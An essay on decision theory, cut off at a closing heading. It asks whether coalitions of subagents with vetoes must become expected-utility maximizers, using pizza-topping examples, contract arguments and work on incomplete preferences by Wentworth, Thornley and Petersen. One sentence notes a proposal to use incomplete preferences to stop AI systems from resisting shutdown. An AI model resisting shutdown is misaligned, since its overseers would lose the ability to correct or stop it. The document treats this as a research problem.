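# Do Coalitions of Subagents Become Expected-Utility Maximizers?

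## Subagents, incomplete preferences and the claim that bargaining removes the gaps

In decision theory, an expected-utility maximizer chooses as if it assigned a number, called a utility, to every outcome and picked the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Committees, households, markets and, on some accounts, human minds make choices but consist of parts that want different things. Such a part is a subagent if it has its own utility function and some say over what the whole does. A coalition is a set of subagents that act together through a decision rule or contract. It can lack a utility function even when every member has one. Some researchers argue that the coalition will acquire one, because members who can make deals with each other will bargain away whatever prevented it from having one.

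In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell show the difficulty with an example in which the two of them must share one pizza. Each can veto any change to the order, and their utilities are as follows.

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

David and John both like sausage pizza best and cheese least, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They disagree about anchovy, which David ranks above pepperoni and mushroom and John ranks below them. Suppose they hold a cheese pizza and accept a swap only if both gain. If they are offered anchovy and then pepperoni, the pizza they end up with is different than if the order is reversed. When anchovy comes first, they take it, and David then vetoes pepperoni. When pepperoni comes first, they take it, and John then vetoes anchovy.

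No single list of numbers describes what the pair wants. If two toppings get the same number whenever the pair prefers neither, mushroom gets the same number as anchovy, and anchovy the same as pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni then get the same number, even though both people prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

### Gaps, ties and the axioms

A preference relation specifies, for every two options X and Y, whether the agent likes X at least as much as Y. If the agent likes X at least as much as Y but not the reverse, it strictly prefers X. If both hold, it is indifferent between them. If neither holds, it has a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

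An agent has no favourite between two options if it is indifferent or if it has a preference gap, but improving one option slightly can distinguish the two cases. Elliott Thornley gives an example of each in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). An agent choosing between two pots of ten dollars is indifferent, and adding a dollar to either pot makes it prefer that pot. An agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may well still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Johan Gustafsson explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) why this test has to be part of the concept of a gap. If we relabelled all the ties of an agent with ordinary preferences as gaps, the agent would be no easier to exploit than before, so the distinction would serve no purpose unless ties and gaps led to different behaviour.

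David and John's joint preferences pass the test for a gap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other two.

The standard account of when an agent does have a utility function comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent likes at least one at least as much as the other.
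- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it also strictly prefers a chance p of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z beats Y, and some other gamble between X and Z loses to Y.

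An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as the agent does. The function's zero point and scale are arbitrary. Doubling every number in David's column would not change his choices, so adding his column to John's cannot show what the pair prefers. That would require an exchange rate between David's units and John's, which the columns do not contain.

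Robert Aumann, who worked on utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the utility axioms (quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation*, 2026). In *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that an agent who keeps the other axioms behaves as if it consulted a set of utility functions and preferred one lottery to another only when all of them agreed. This extends the pizza example, in which David and John each have a veto, to gambles. A coin toss between sausage and cheese is worth 2 on average to each of them. Neither objects to getting it in place of mushroom, but neither would want it in place of pepperoni. They disagree about whether it is better than anchovy, so the pair's preferences still have a gap there.

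An outcome or plan is dominated if another available one is better for some subagent and worse for none. (Thornley defines the term for a single agent, using the respects the agent cares about. The two definitions are equivalent if each subagent's utility is one such respect.) The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable results that are not dominated. With all five toppings on the menu, the frontier is sausage alone. If the sausage runs out, the frontier is pepperoni and anchovy. Mushroom is still excluded because pepperoni is better for both subagents.

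### From markets to committees to contracts

The debate began with the question of what a financial market's utility function is, as Wentworth recounts in the 2022 interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* on AXRP. Under the efficient market hypothesis, nobody can reliably extract money from a financial market. Under a common reading of some results known as coherence theorems, a system from which nobody can extract money must be maximizing expected utility, which would mean the market has a utility function.

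Wentworth concluded that it has none. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and after a spell of trading with outsiders hold 150 of each. They might now give two shares of one for one of the other, or insist on one for one, depending on how they got there, because some routes enrich the traders who favour Apple and others enrich those who favour Google. The same total holdings go with different preferences about the next trade. (The share numbers are only illustrative; Wentworth did not have a worked case to hand.)

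Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) turned this into a general model. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than it could have been. The simplest kind relies on circular preferences. In Gustafsson's example, a job candidate who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A pays a dean twenty dollars for each swap around the circle, and ends up with the original contract and sixty dollars less. A committee that acts only by unanimous consent is safe from this kind of pump, because no member will agree to a swap that leaves that member worse off. The committee's preferences still have gaps, and Wentworth read each gap as a settled disposition to keep whatever the committee already has.

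Conversely, any system with finitely many possible states and no cycles in its preferences can be modeled as a committee. Its states can be placed in a space with several axes so that one state is higher than another on every axis exactly when the system prefers it. Each axis is then the utility function of one committee member. The smallest number of axes needed is called the order dimension. An agent with a complete ranking needs one axis, and David and John need two.

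Wentworth rejected a simpler fix, which is to rank all the states in a single order that respects every preference the system has and use the positions as utilities. Such an order, called a completion, always exists. David and John have three strict completions, because anchovy can go above pepperoni, between pepperoni and mushroom, or below mushroom. But picking one treats the missing preference as a fact that hasn't been discovered yet, and when a committee has vetoes, there is no such fact to discover.

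These two uses of the word "committee" are not interchangeable. Unlike the axes of a diagram, David and John can talk to each other and make promises. An argument that bargaining fills the gaps therefore needs either real parts that can make deals or a single agent that can change its own preferences. Showing that an agent's choices can be represented as a committee doesn't establish either.

Nate Soares, another researcher on AI alignment, accepted that a market can be safe from money pumps without having a utility function, but denied that a market of capable traders would remain without one. Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023) reconstructs their exchange, using examples that Soares supplied. Wentworth, asked for comment, reported no important misrepresentation. In one example, Alice and Bob get two offers. Alice vetoes the first, under which she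 would lose a pepper and Bob would gain two mushrooms. Bob vetoes the second, under which Alice would gain three peppers and he would lose two mushrooms. Neither has been money-pumped, but if they had taken both offers, Alice would have gained two peppers and Bob would have lost nothing. Alice could then have given Bob a pepper, leaving each of them one pepper ahead. Soares argued that people who value peppers will find a way to do this. If the rules forbid such payments, they can agree in advance to let deals through. For example, suppose two traders know that a fair coin will decide which of them is offered a million dollars at a cost of one dollar to the other. Both should promise beforehand not to veto the deal.

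I think the important concession in the dialogue is a different one.

Soares granted that, because utilities have no common scale, Alice and Bob cannot use their utility functions alone to decide how to split the gain, and also need some shared idea of what is fair. He also granted that many existing systems are even worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding money pumps. Wentworth's example was the pancreas and the thalamus, which will not start trading energy even if doing so makes sense in theory. So the objection applies to coalitions whose members can spot a joint gain and arrange to collect it, and the 2019 model can still describe many others.

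Thornley's entry in the AI Alignment Awards contest revived the exchange. It proposed using incomplete preferences to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown, and Thornley later developed the idea in *The shutdown problem* (2024). Thornley had also argued, in February 2023, that none of the results cited as coherence theorems shows that an agent must maximize expected utility or else pursue dominated strategies. For example, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes completeness and does not concern exploitation.

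In June 2023 Wentworth and Lorell wrote up Soares's objection. Wentworth withdrew the opening of the 2019 essay and now held that "incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy". His reason was that David and John would both gain by signing a contract, randomized if necessary, that fills in their missing preferences. Wentworth and Lorell offered this as an intuitive argument and hoped someone else would make it rigorous.

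### Three claims in one phrase

To say that a coalition "becomes coherent" can mean any of these:

1. It ends up with a complete ranking of outcomes.
2. It reaches the Pareto frontier.
3. It maximizes one weighted sum of its members' utilities, with the same weights in all its decisions.

The sections that follow test them separately, since an argument for one may do nothing for the others.

A complete ranking is easy to produce and may still be bad. If David and John adopted a rule that put cheese first and sausage last, their ranking would be complete, but they would eat badly. Even a sensible ranking is not enough for expected-utility maximization, because it does not determine which gambles the pair should take. Let w be David's share of the weight and 1 − w John's. Pepperoni then scores 3 − w, mushroom 2 − w and anchovy 1 + 2w. Any w between one third and two thirds gives the same order: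 pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom. But if the pair must choose between anchovy for certain and a coin toss between pepperoni and mushroom, they should take the toss if w is 0.4 and the anchovy if w is 0.6.

The pair of subagents also doesn't need a shared ranking to reach the frontier. Once only pepperoni and anchovy are left, the pair can keep whichever arrives first and never eat a dominated pizza.

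Fixed weights matter once there are several decisions. Suppose the shop has only pepperoni and anchovy on some evenings, and only mushroom and anchovy on others. David and John take turns choosing, and their utilities add up across evenings. David always picks anchovy and John never does. Each evening's choice is undominated on its own. But if David picks pepperoni on one of his pepperoni evenings, he loses 1 and John gains 2, and if John picks anchovy on one of his mushroom evenings, he loses 1 and David gains 2. With both changes, each is one point better off. Equal weights would have picked these same two pizzas.

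*Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2014) restates a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If the members and the group all satisfy the four axioms, and the group goes along with whatever the members unanimously favour, then the group ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem assumes that the group's preferences are complete. Without that assumption, Danan and colleagues show, the group has a set of weightings instead of one, and prefers one lottery to another only where every weighting gives that ranking. David and John with their vetoes are the extreme case, in which the set contains every value of w from 0 to 1. Bargaining turns them into one maximizer only if it shrinks that set to a single w and then keeps w fixed.

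## How two subagents with vetoes can contract their way to a complete ranking

The contract in *Why Not Subagents?* starts from the pizza table and a fixed trading routine. A few times in a row (three in the original), someone offers to replace David and John's current pizza with a randomly chosen one, and either of them can veto the swap. Under this routine, the pair accepts a swap exactly when it jointly prefers the new topping, so an observer could infer its preferences from the swaps it accepts.

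Two of the vetoes can together leave both John and David worse off. John blocks the swap from mushroom, worth 2 to him, to anchovy, worth 1. David blocks the swap from anchovy, worth 3 to him, to pepperoni, worth 2. Suppose the pair has mushroom one evening and can swap it only for anchovy, then has anchovy the next evening and can swap it only for pepperoni. With both vetoes, they eat mushroom and then anchovy. Without them, they would eat anchovy and then pepperoni, and each would be a point better off over the two evenings.

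### Trading vetoes

John and David can sign a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David gives up his veto on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now ranks all five toppings, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. In Soares's dialogue, Alice could compensate Bob by giving him a pepper. Nobody can hand over part of a preference about a shared pizza, so David and John compensate each other by allowing swaps they dislike.

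Whether the deal is worth signing depends on how often each swap is offered. Suppose the pair is equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and gets at most one offer. If they start with mushroom, they are offered anchovy with probability 1/4 and otherwise get no offer. If they start with anchovy, they are always offered pepperoni. The table gives the probability of ending with each topping and each subagent's expected utility.

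| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Both waive | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 2.375 | 1.75 |
| John waives, David waives with probability 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1.625 | 2.125 |

David will refuse the plain exchange of vetoes because he would lose his anchovy whenever the pair started with it, and John's concession would bring anchovy back only one time in eight.

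Wentworth and Lorell's remedy is to randomize. When the pair signs the contract, they draw a random number that determines whether David gives up his veto. If the chance that he gives it up is 1/4, the pair ends up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only change is that a probability of 1/8 moves from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer, so each gains an eighth of a point. A commenter on the post imagined an entrepreneur doing the same for neighbours who keep vetoing each other's building projects. Each neighbour would agree to withhold an objection with some probability, and the entrepreneur would choose the probabilities so that everyone expected to benefit.

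Keeping anchovy constant makes the proof easy, but other contracts would also work. If John waives his veto for certain, both gain whenever the probability that David waives his is above 1/8 and below 1/2. John wants this probability as high as possible and David wants it as low as possible, so they still have to bargain over it. Soares suggested a rule for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. Under his rule, each player should get a utility halfway between those of their best and worst deals. Here that gives a probability of 5/16, with expected utilities of about 1.69 for John and 2.09 for David. Rescaling either man's utilities would not change the probability. The post itself leaves the choice as an open bargaining problem and acknowledges that the pair could stay with a dominated arrangement if bargaining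 broke down.

### From toppings to any finite set of states

The general argument applies to any system that moves between finitely many states and accepts a move only if it prefers the new state. Wentworth and Lorell call its preferences strongly incomplete if, for some states A, B and C, the system prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. In the pizza example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy.

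Suppose the system adds a preference for C over A with probability p, and a preference for B over C with probability q. The system ends up in C more often as p rises and less often as q rises, and both effects are continuous. The aim is to find values of p and q, not both zero, that leave the frequency of C unchanged.

We first set p and q to 1. If C is now rarer than it was originally, we keep p at 1 and lower q. When q reaches 0, C is more common than it was originally, because only the change that favours C is left. By the intermediate value theorem, some value of q between 0 and 1 therefore gives C its original frequency. If C is instead more common when both are 1, we keep q at 1 and lower p. In the worked example, setting both to 1 cuts the frequency of anchovy from 1/2 to 1/8, so p stays at 1. The frequency is then 5/8 − q/2, which equals 1/2 when q is 1/4.

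Since C is as frequent as before, on net the contract moves some probability from A to B. Every subagent prefers B to A, so they all have a reason to sign. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because as long as any remain, some contract would improve on them.

One commenter on the post objected that the randomized contract can still miss gains. Suppose the only offers are to swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni, and the second kind is three times as common. John then always waives his veto, and David waives his with probability 1/3. On an evening when the pair holds mushroom and gets one offer of each kind, in that order, it reaches pepperoni only a third of the time. Otherwise it stops at anchovy, which is worse for John than the mushroom he gave up. The reply was that any contract that improves on the vetoes is enough to show that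 they were dominated, even if it isn't the best contract.

A better contract for that evening would have David promise to give up any anchovy the pair got in exchange for mushroom, and keep his veto over giving up anchovy they had from the start. This needs no random numbers, and both of them expect to gain if the pair goes on to get pepperoni more than half the time after exchanging mushroom for anchovy. But the pair now treats anchovy differently depending on how they got it. No strict ranking of toppings fits that behaviour, though a ranking with anchovy and pepperoni tied does if the pair breaks the tie by how they got the anchovy.

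### Why preferences without strong incompleteness can be ranked

The other half of the argument must show that a utility function describes the preferences that remain once strong incompleteness is gone. Two states go in the same group if the system has no preference between them. This grouping works only if having no preference between X and Y, and none between Y and Z, implies having none between X and Z. If the system did have a preference between X and Z, Y would be unranked against both, which is strong incompleteness.

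Every state belongs to one group, and the system has a preference between any two states from different groups. For any two groups, these preferences all favor the same group. To see why, suppose X and X′ are in one group and Y is in another, and the system prefers X to Y but Y to X′. By transitivity it would prefer X to X′, so they could not be in the same group. The groups can therefore be ranked from least to most preferred. Numbering them in that order and giving each state its group's number produces a utility function.

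Under the randomized pizza contract, for example, there is a 3/4 chance that John loses his veto and David keeps his. The resulting ranking puts cheese lowest, then mushroom, then anchovy and pepperoni together, and sausage highest. The pair still will not trade between anchovy and pepperoni in either direction, which Wentworth and Lorell count as indifference. A standard utility maximizer would make either trade when indifferent, but they argue that this difference disappears if the agent asks for a small payment before making any trade.

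This works only while the menu stays the same. If a slightly better pepperoni pizza is added, worth 2.1 to David and 3.1 to John, both prefer it to ordinary pepperoni, but David still won't give up anchovy for it. The preferences are strongly incomplete again, and the pair needs another contract. The apparent tie was a preferential gap all along, but the five-topping menu included no pizza that would show the difference. A lasting contract must also cover pizzas that might be added later.

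### Ranking states and ranking gambles

Only the order of the numbers on the rungs is meaningful. As the earlier example with weights showed, the order pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom does not determine whether the pair should take anchovy for certain or a coin toss between the other two. The proof therefore shows that the pair has a utility function over toppings, but not that it maximizes expected utility over lotteries.

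To be an expected-utility maximizer, the pair would also have to satisfy continuity and independence. The textbook chapter *Risk* lists a fifth axiom, reduction, which requires treating a gamble whose prizes are other gambles as one gamble with the same final odds. The contract supplies completeness and transitivity for a finite list of pizzas, but neither the contract nor the proof covers how the pair ranks lotteries over them.

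The way David and John agree to the contract conflicts with expected-utility maximization. If John's waiver is certain and David keeps his veto, John expects 1.375, less than the 1.5 he had without a contract, so he refuses. If both waivers are certain, David refuses. Yet both accept a lottery in which John's waiver is certain and David's takes effect with probability 1/4. A lottery's expected utility lies between those of its prizes, so an expected-utility maximizer that preferred this lottery to having no contract would also prefer at least one of the two certain arrangements to having no contract. David and John are therefore not a single maximizer while they are signing, though they may become one afterwards.

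In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, Scott Garrabrant argues that such behaviour is not a fault in a group. He rejects the independence axiom, using the example of a married couple choosing where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. If the couple would rather toss a coin than settle on either city, no expected-utility function describes their preferences. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* suggested that the commitments that restore completeness might be what undermines independence, and was told that this was an open question.

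### Beliefs, offers that never come, and the lifeboat

In the worked example, both men know how likely each offer is. Suppose instead that John puts the chance of being offered anchovy for mushroom at 1/4 and David puts it at 1/20. In return for waiving his veto, John wants David to waive his with a probability of more than 1/8. David thinks John's concession is nearly worthless and will not go above 1/10. No probability satisfies both men, and letting John randomize as well would not help, because it would lower both limits in the same proportion. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge the problem and note that people who disagree about probabilities can bet with each other or insure each other, which might make a deal possible.

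Offers of probability zero are harder to handle. Let r be the chance of an anchovy offer. Under the contract that keeps anchovy constant, each man gains r/2, which is 0.125 points at the original r of 1/4. At r = 1/100 the gain is only 0.005 points, and a little trouble in drawing up the contract would cancel it. At r = 0 David gets nothing in return for giving up his veto, so there is no contract.

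The authors conceded in the comments that the argument does not work as written in that case. Wentworth still argues that the pair could complete its preferences by agreeing to a swap that will never come up, though it would be indifferent between doing so and changing nothing. He also expects such cases to matter less in a large world with many chances to trade. But if the subagents are indifferent, neither has a reason to agree to the swap. Where an offer is impossible, the argument therefore shows only that completing the preferences would be harmless, not that the subagents will do it.

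Another commenter argued that the pizza example works because swaps can be undone and chances to trade keep coming. Suppose David is dead and John is in prison. It would be better for John to be free, but he and David would never have agreed on whether either situation was better or worse than John being dead and David alive, so their joint preferences are strongly incomplete. The pizza contract would take them from "John in prison, David dead" to "John dead, David alive" and then to "John free, David dead", but the last step would require bringing John back to life.

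Other participants replied that this was equivalent to an offer of probability zero, and the arithmetic above supports them. Irreversibility adds a deadline. One of them observed that "John dies tomorrow" can still be traded away today, so the parties can still make a contract if they do so before the irreversible event.

The same commenter then proposed a harder case. John and David are both slowly dying on a desert island, and a rescue boat may come with room for only one of them. Neither would agree to the other being saved, and the commenter expected bargaining to fail and one of them to kill the other. Someone objected that these preferences are not strongly incomplete, and that there are just two goals that cannot both be met.

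John and David can still both gain from a contract. Suppose a fight would save only John 60% of the time, save only David 20% of the time, and kill both the rest of the time. Both would have a better chance of surviving if they drew lots, with John's chance of winning set anywhere between 60% and 80%. They can see this before the boat comes, even though the result will be final. After the draw, however, the loser has nothing left to gain by keeping the promise. The lifeboat is therefore a good counterexample to the assumption that people will carry out a mutually beneficial contract, but not to the claim that one exists.

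### Short-sighted traders who sign far-sighted contracts

Under their trading rule, the pair compare the pizza they hold with the one they are offered and ignore what might come later. This is safe enough when every offer would replace whatever they hold. But if people offer to swap one particular pizza for another, a disliked pizza can be worth having because the pair can trade it for a better one. Wentworth and Lorell imagine many vegetarians eager to swap their sausage pizza for mushroom. If such a trade were certain, mushroom would be as good as sausage, worth 4 to each man. A contract that moved the pair from mushroom to pepperoni would then leave John one point worse off and David two points worse off every time it took effect.

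The proposed remedy is to replace each utility with an instrumental value, which includes the value of the trades a pizza can lead to. A mushroom pizza that nobody has taken loses value as closing time approaches, and loses value immediately if the pair learns that fewer vegetarians are coming. So the contract would have to be a policy that specifies what the pair accepts at each moment, given what it holds and what it has learned. Such a policy always determines a choice, but the choice between mushroom and pepperoni may be different at seven o'clock than at nine.

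It is also odd that the subagents ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign contracts. The paper calls this inconsistent myopia and describes some situations in which it makes sense. A designer, evolution, or stochastic gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training) may fix a short-sighted system's preferences in advance.

Thornley replied in the comments with a dilemma. An agent that looks ahead can see that accepting anchovy may lead to pepperoni, so it can take the swap without changing its preferences. An agent that does not look ahead never finds out that it could have had pepperoni, so it has no reason to change them. The argument as Wentworth and Lorell stated it applies only when a far-sighted outsider adjusts a short-sighted agent. Thornley called that a cool result, but said it did not support the traditional coherence argument,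 in which advanced agents notice their own losses and correct themselves.

Thornley also doubted that the outsider would always have a reason to complete the preferences. Let A+ and B+ be slight improvements on A and B, and suppose the agent has no preference between A and B. The designer expects one of two traps, each with probability 1/2. In the A+ trap, choosing B would lead to an offer of A+, so an agent that chooses A ends up with a dominated result. In the B+ trap, choosing A would lead to an offer of B+, so choosing B is the mistake. If the agent chooses A with probability p, it makes a mistake with probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is 1/2 for any p. Fixing a preference between A and B changes only p, so it does not make a mistake less likely.

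The calculation assumes that the agent chooses A with the same probability in both traps. But a pair with vetoes keeps whatever it has. If it starts with A in the A+ trap and with B in the B+ trap, it gets stuck both times. Ranking B above A would get it out of the A+ trap and leave it no worse off in the B+ trap. The example is a reason not to complete the preferences of an agent that picks at random, but David and John would still benefit from completing theirs.

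The dilemma about foresight is harder to answer. Wentworth and Lorell propose giving the subagents instrumental values, which removes the inconsistency by making them look ahead while they trade. But if they look ahead, it is no longer obvious that they need a contract. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* denies that incomplete preferences force an agent into strictly dominated strategies.

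## Whether an agent that plans ahead needs the contract

Petersen's denial concerns agents that look ahead, and two short sequences of offers show what looking ahead changes. In both, the agent holds A and can swap it for B, and it has no preference between them. If it makes the swap, it gets one more offer. In the single-souring money pump, it can swap B for A−, which is slightly worse than A. In the single-sweetening money pump, it can swap B for A+, which is slightly better than A. The agent has no preference between B and A− or between B and A+ either. (In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, a souring of something is the same thing made certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about, and a sweetening is the reverse.)

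David and John face the souring pump if they hold pepperoni and are offered anchovy and then mushroom. They face the sweetening pump if they hold mushroom and are offered anchovy and then pepperoni.

### Two ways to lose by having a gap

In the souring pump, an agent that swaps freely whenever it has no preference can go from A to B and then from B to A−, although it could have kept A. Its preferences allow each swap but don't require it, whereas Gustafsson's job candidate strictly prefers each new contract. The pump also works only if the agent disregards, when offered A−, that it gave up A. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, accept that money-pump arguments against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences. Thornley argues more generally in *There are no coherence theorems* that the conclusion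 of a money-pump argument is not a theorem, because it depends on substantive assumptions about the agent that may be false.

The veto rule from the pizza example, which allows a swap only for something strictly preferred, is safe in the souring pump because the agent keeps A. In the sweetening pump the agent also keeps A, so it never gets the chance to take A+.

Thornley proposed a different rule in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* and called it Caprice, after a similar rule that Brian Weatherson devised for agents with several probability functions. The agent lists the possible results of every sequence of trades open to it. It rules out a result as dominated if another is at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one, then picks arbitrarily among the rest. In the souring pump the possible results are A, B and A−, and the agent rules out A− because A is better.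 It may keep A or trade it for B, but if it takes B it must keep it. In the sweetening pump the possible results are A, B and A+, and the agent rules out A because A+ is better. It must accept B, and may then keep it or trade it for A+. In both pumps the agent avoids dominated results and still has no preference between B and any version of A.

This rule works for a single agent, but David and John would have to agree to follow it. If they have mushroom, the rule requires John not to veto a swap to anchovy, and he needs David to promise not to veto a later swap to pepperoni. This is the contract described in the last section, which covers a sequence of swaps without ranking anchovy against pepperoni.

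In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen drew the same distinction between assembling a group from subagents and making one agent with incomplete preferences. A commenter objected that a single agent could notice that its preferences split into several utility functions and trade them off against one another, as a committee would. It could, but it would need something to gain from the trade, and in these two pumps an agent that follows the Caprice rule already gets that gain.

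### What a commitment can add to foresight

Thornley's dilemma about foresight distinguishes agents that plan ahead from short-sighted ones. Under the Caprice rule, an agent that foresees A+ takes B and needs no contract. A short-sighted agent never learns what it missed, and Thornley compared it to someone who fails to buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

As the last section explained, if the A+ and B+ traps are equally likely, committing a short-sighted agent to A or to B leaves its chance of a dominated result at 0.5. If the A+ trap has probability 0.6 and the B+ trap 0.4, the designer can lower that chance to 0.4 by making the agent always choose B. No fixed preference between A and B does better, but an agent that sees which trap it is in and follows the Caprice rule avoids both.

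Counting dominated results can also be a poor way to judge a commitment, even for an agent with complete preferences. Suppose an agent values A+ at 101, A at 100 and A− at 50. If it gives up A for A−, it has a 60% chance of being offered A+ and otherwise keeps A−. Always giving up A leads to a dominated result 40% of the time and averages 80.6, while always keeping A misses A+ 60% of the time but averages 100.

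### Petersen's rule for larger decision trees

Petersen's version of the idea covers decision trees of any finite size and doesn't assume that preferences are transitive. It starts from a choice rule called strong maximality, which Bradley (2015) named in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The agent first discards every option that is strictly worse than another. If it is indifferent between a remaining option and a discarded one, it discards the remaining one too, and it repeats this step until nothing changes. The extra step makes no difference for David and John, because their joint preferences are transitive. It matters for agents that satisfy only Suzumura consistency, which means that no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference. Bradley proved that strong maximality always leaves at least one option if and only if preferences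 meet this condition.

Dynamic Strong Maximality, or DSM, applies strong maximality to plans. At each step the agent finds the strongly maximal plans among those still open to it. It may choose any of these that was not strictly worse than another available plan at an earlier step. In the souring pump, an agent holding B may have no preference between B and A−, but A− was worse than A when A was available, so the agent keeps B. The added condition only narrows the choice among strongly maximal plans, so the agent never has to choose against a strict preference.

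Petersen's post separates two kinds of safety. An agent is unexploitable if its own preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would allow either. Opportunism is harder to satisfy, and it is the one the veto rule fails in the sweetening pump.

If an agent knows the whole decision tree and there are no chance events, strong maximality makes it unexploitable even if it is short-sighted. An agent that uses DSM, has foresight, and reconsiders its plan at every step is also opportunistic, meaning it can reach every result that was strongly maximal at the start and no others. This remains true with chance events, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

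That proviso fails in some problems, such as those in which someone predicts the agent's later choice and acts on the prediction. Petersen handles these with backward induction, in which the agent works out what it would do at the last step and reasons back to the present. An agent that combines backward induction with ordinary strong maximality can miss a sure gain, because it compares only the options that remain at each point. With DSM, it doesn't miss sure gains, whether or not probabilities depend on later plans. An agent capable of resolute choice can pick a whole plan at the start and never reopen it, so it never carries out a plan that was worse than another at the outset.

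The remaining case is growing awareness, in which the agent reaches what it thought was the end and finds another choice, to which it had given no probability. Suppose David and John swap pepperoni for anchovy, thinking trading is over, and someone then offers them mushroom. Petersen extends DSM so that an agent never settles for something strictly worse than what it knew it could have had. Under this rule, David and John must keep the anchovy, even though they have no preference between anchovy and mushroom.

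No rule can help an agent that learns of an unexpected good option only after making a choice that rules it out. David and John might keep their mushroom and then learn that accepting anchovy would have led to an offer of pepperoni. A single agent that was indifferent between mushroom and anchovy could have made the same mistake, so Petersen attributes the loss to missing information rather than incomplete preferences.

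### Trammelling

The forced choice of anchovy over mushroom is a small example of what Petersen calls trammelling. As an agent's choices accumulate, past choices may restrict later ones until the agent acts as if its preferences were complete. The rule that keeps the agent from dominated results would then also turn it into a utility maximizer, only more slowly.

Petersen's answer depends on what the agent knows. Petersen and a co-author, Eric Chen, argue that no trammelling occurs if the agent knows the tree, including the odds of any chance events. The agent chooses among whole plans, and it could have followed any plan that was permissible at the start through to the end. They offer this as a conceptual argument, not a theorem. Petersen also proves that if the agent is unaware of part of the tree, but that part contains no new outcomes, its choice among the outcomes it originally considered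 acceptable remains arbitrary.

When new outcomes do appear, trammelling can happen, but only to a limited extent. Petersen sorts outcomes into comparability classes, so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two in different classes. However many choices the agent makes, its choice stays arbitrary among at least as many outcomes as there are classes, roughly the best outcomes in each class. With only pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy on the menu, pepperoni and mushroom form one class and anchovy another, so the pair is always free to choose between pepperoni and anchovy.

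The theorem assumes that there are no chance events and that comparability is transitive. The second assumption is demanding. If cheese is added to those three toppings, it is comparable with both mushroom and anchovy because David and John both like it least. Transitivity would then require mushroom and anchovy to be comparable, which they aren't. Any outcome that everyone considers the worst, or the best, violates this assumption unless preferences are already complete, so the bound doesn't cover the original five-topping menu. Another of Petersen's results, which doesn't need transitivity, is that choice remains arbitrary among available outcomes that are mutually incomparable and not strictly worse than anything else the agent has considered.

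In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that the rule "frontloads all the trammelling". The agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences favouring that plan. On this view, it makes no difference that other plans were also permissible.

In an example that illustrates both positions, David and John choose between pepperoni and anchovy pizza on one evening and between mushroom and anchovy on another. They know both choices in advance, and each person's utility adds up across evenings.

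| Pepperoni or anchovy | Mushroom or anchovy | John | David |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni | Mushroom | 5 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | Anchovy | 4 | 5 |
| Anchovy | Anchovy | 2 | 6 |
| Anchovy | Mushroom | 3 | 4 |

Only the last plan is dominated, since pepperoni followed by anchovy is better for both members. The other three match the pair's three strict completions, with anchovy at the bottom, in the middle and at the top. The dominated plan matches no completion because it would require anchovy to rank above pepperoni, pepperoni above mushroom, and mushroom above anchovy. So Wentworth is right that a pair following any permissible plan looks like a pair with a complete ranking. But three plans are permissible, and the pair's preferences don't determine which one it follows.

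Petersen and Chen compare this to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up. That doesn't mean it prefers hay, and tomorrow it may go to the water.

### One path or all the permissible paths

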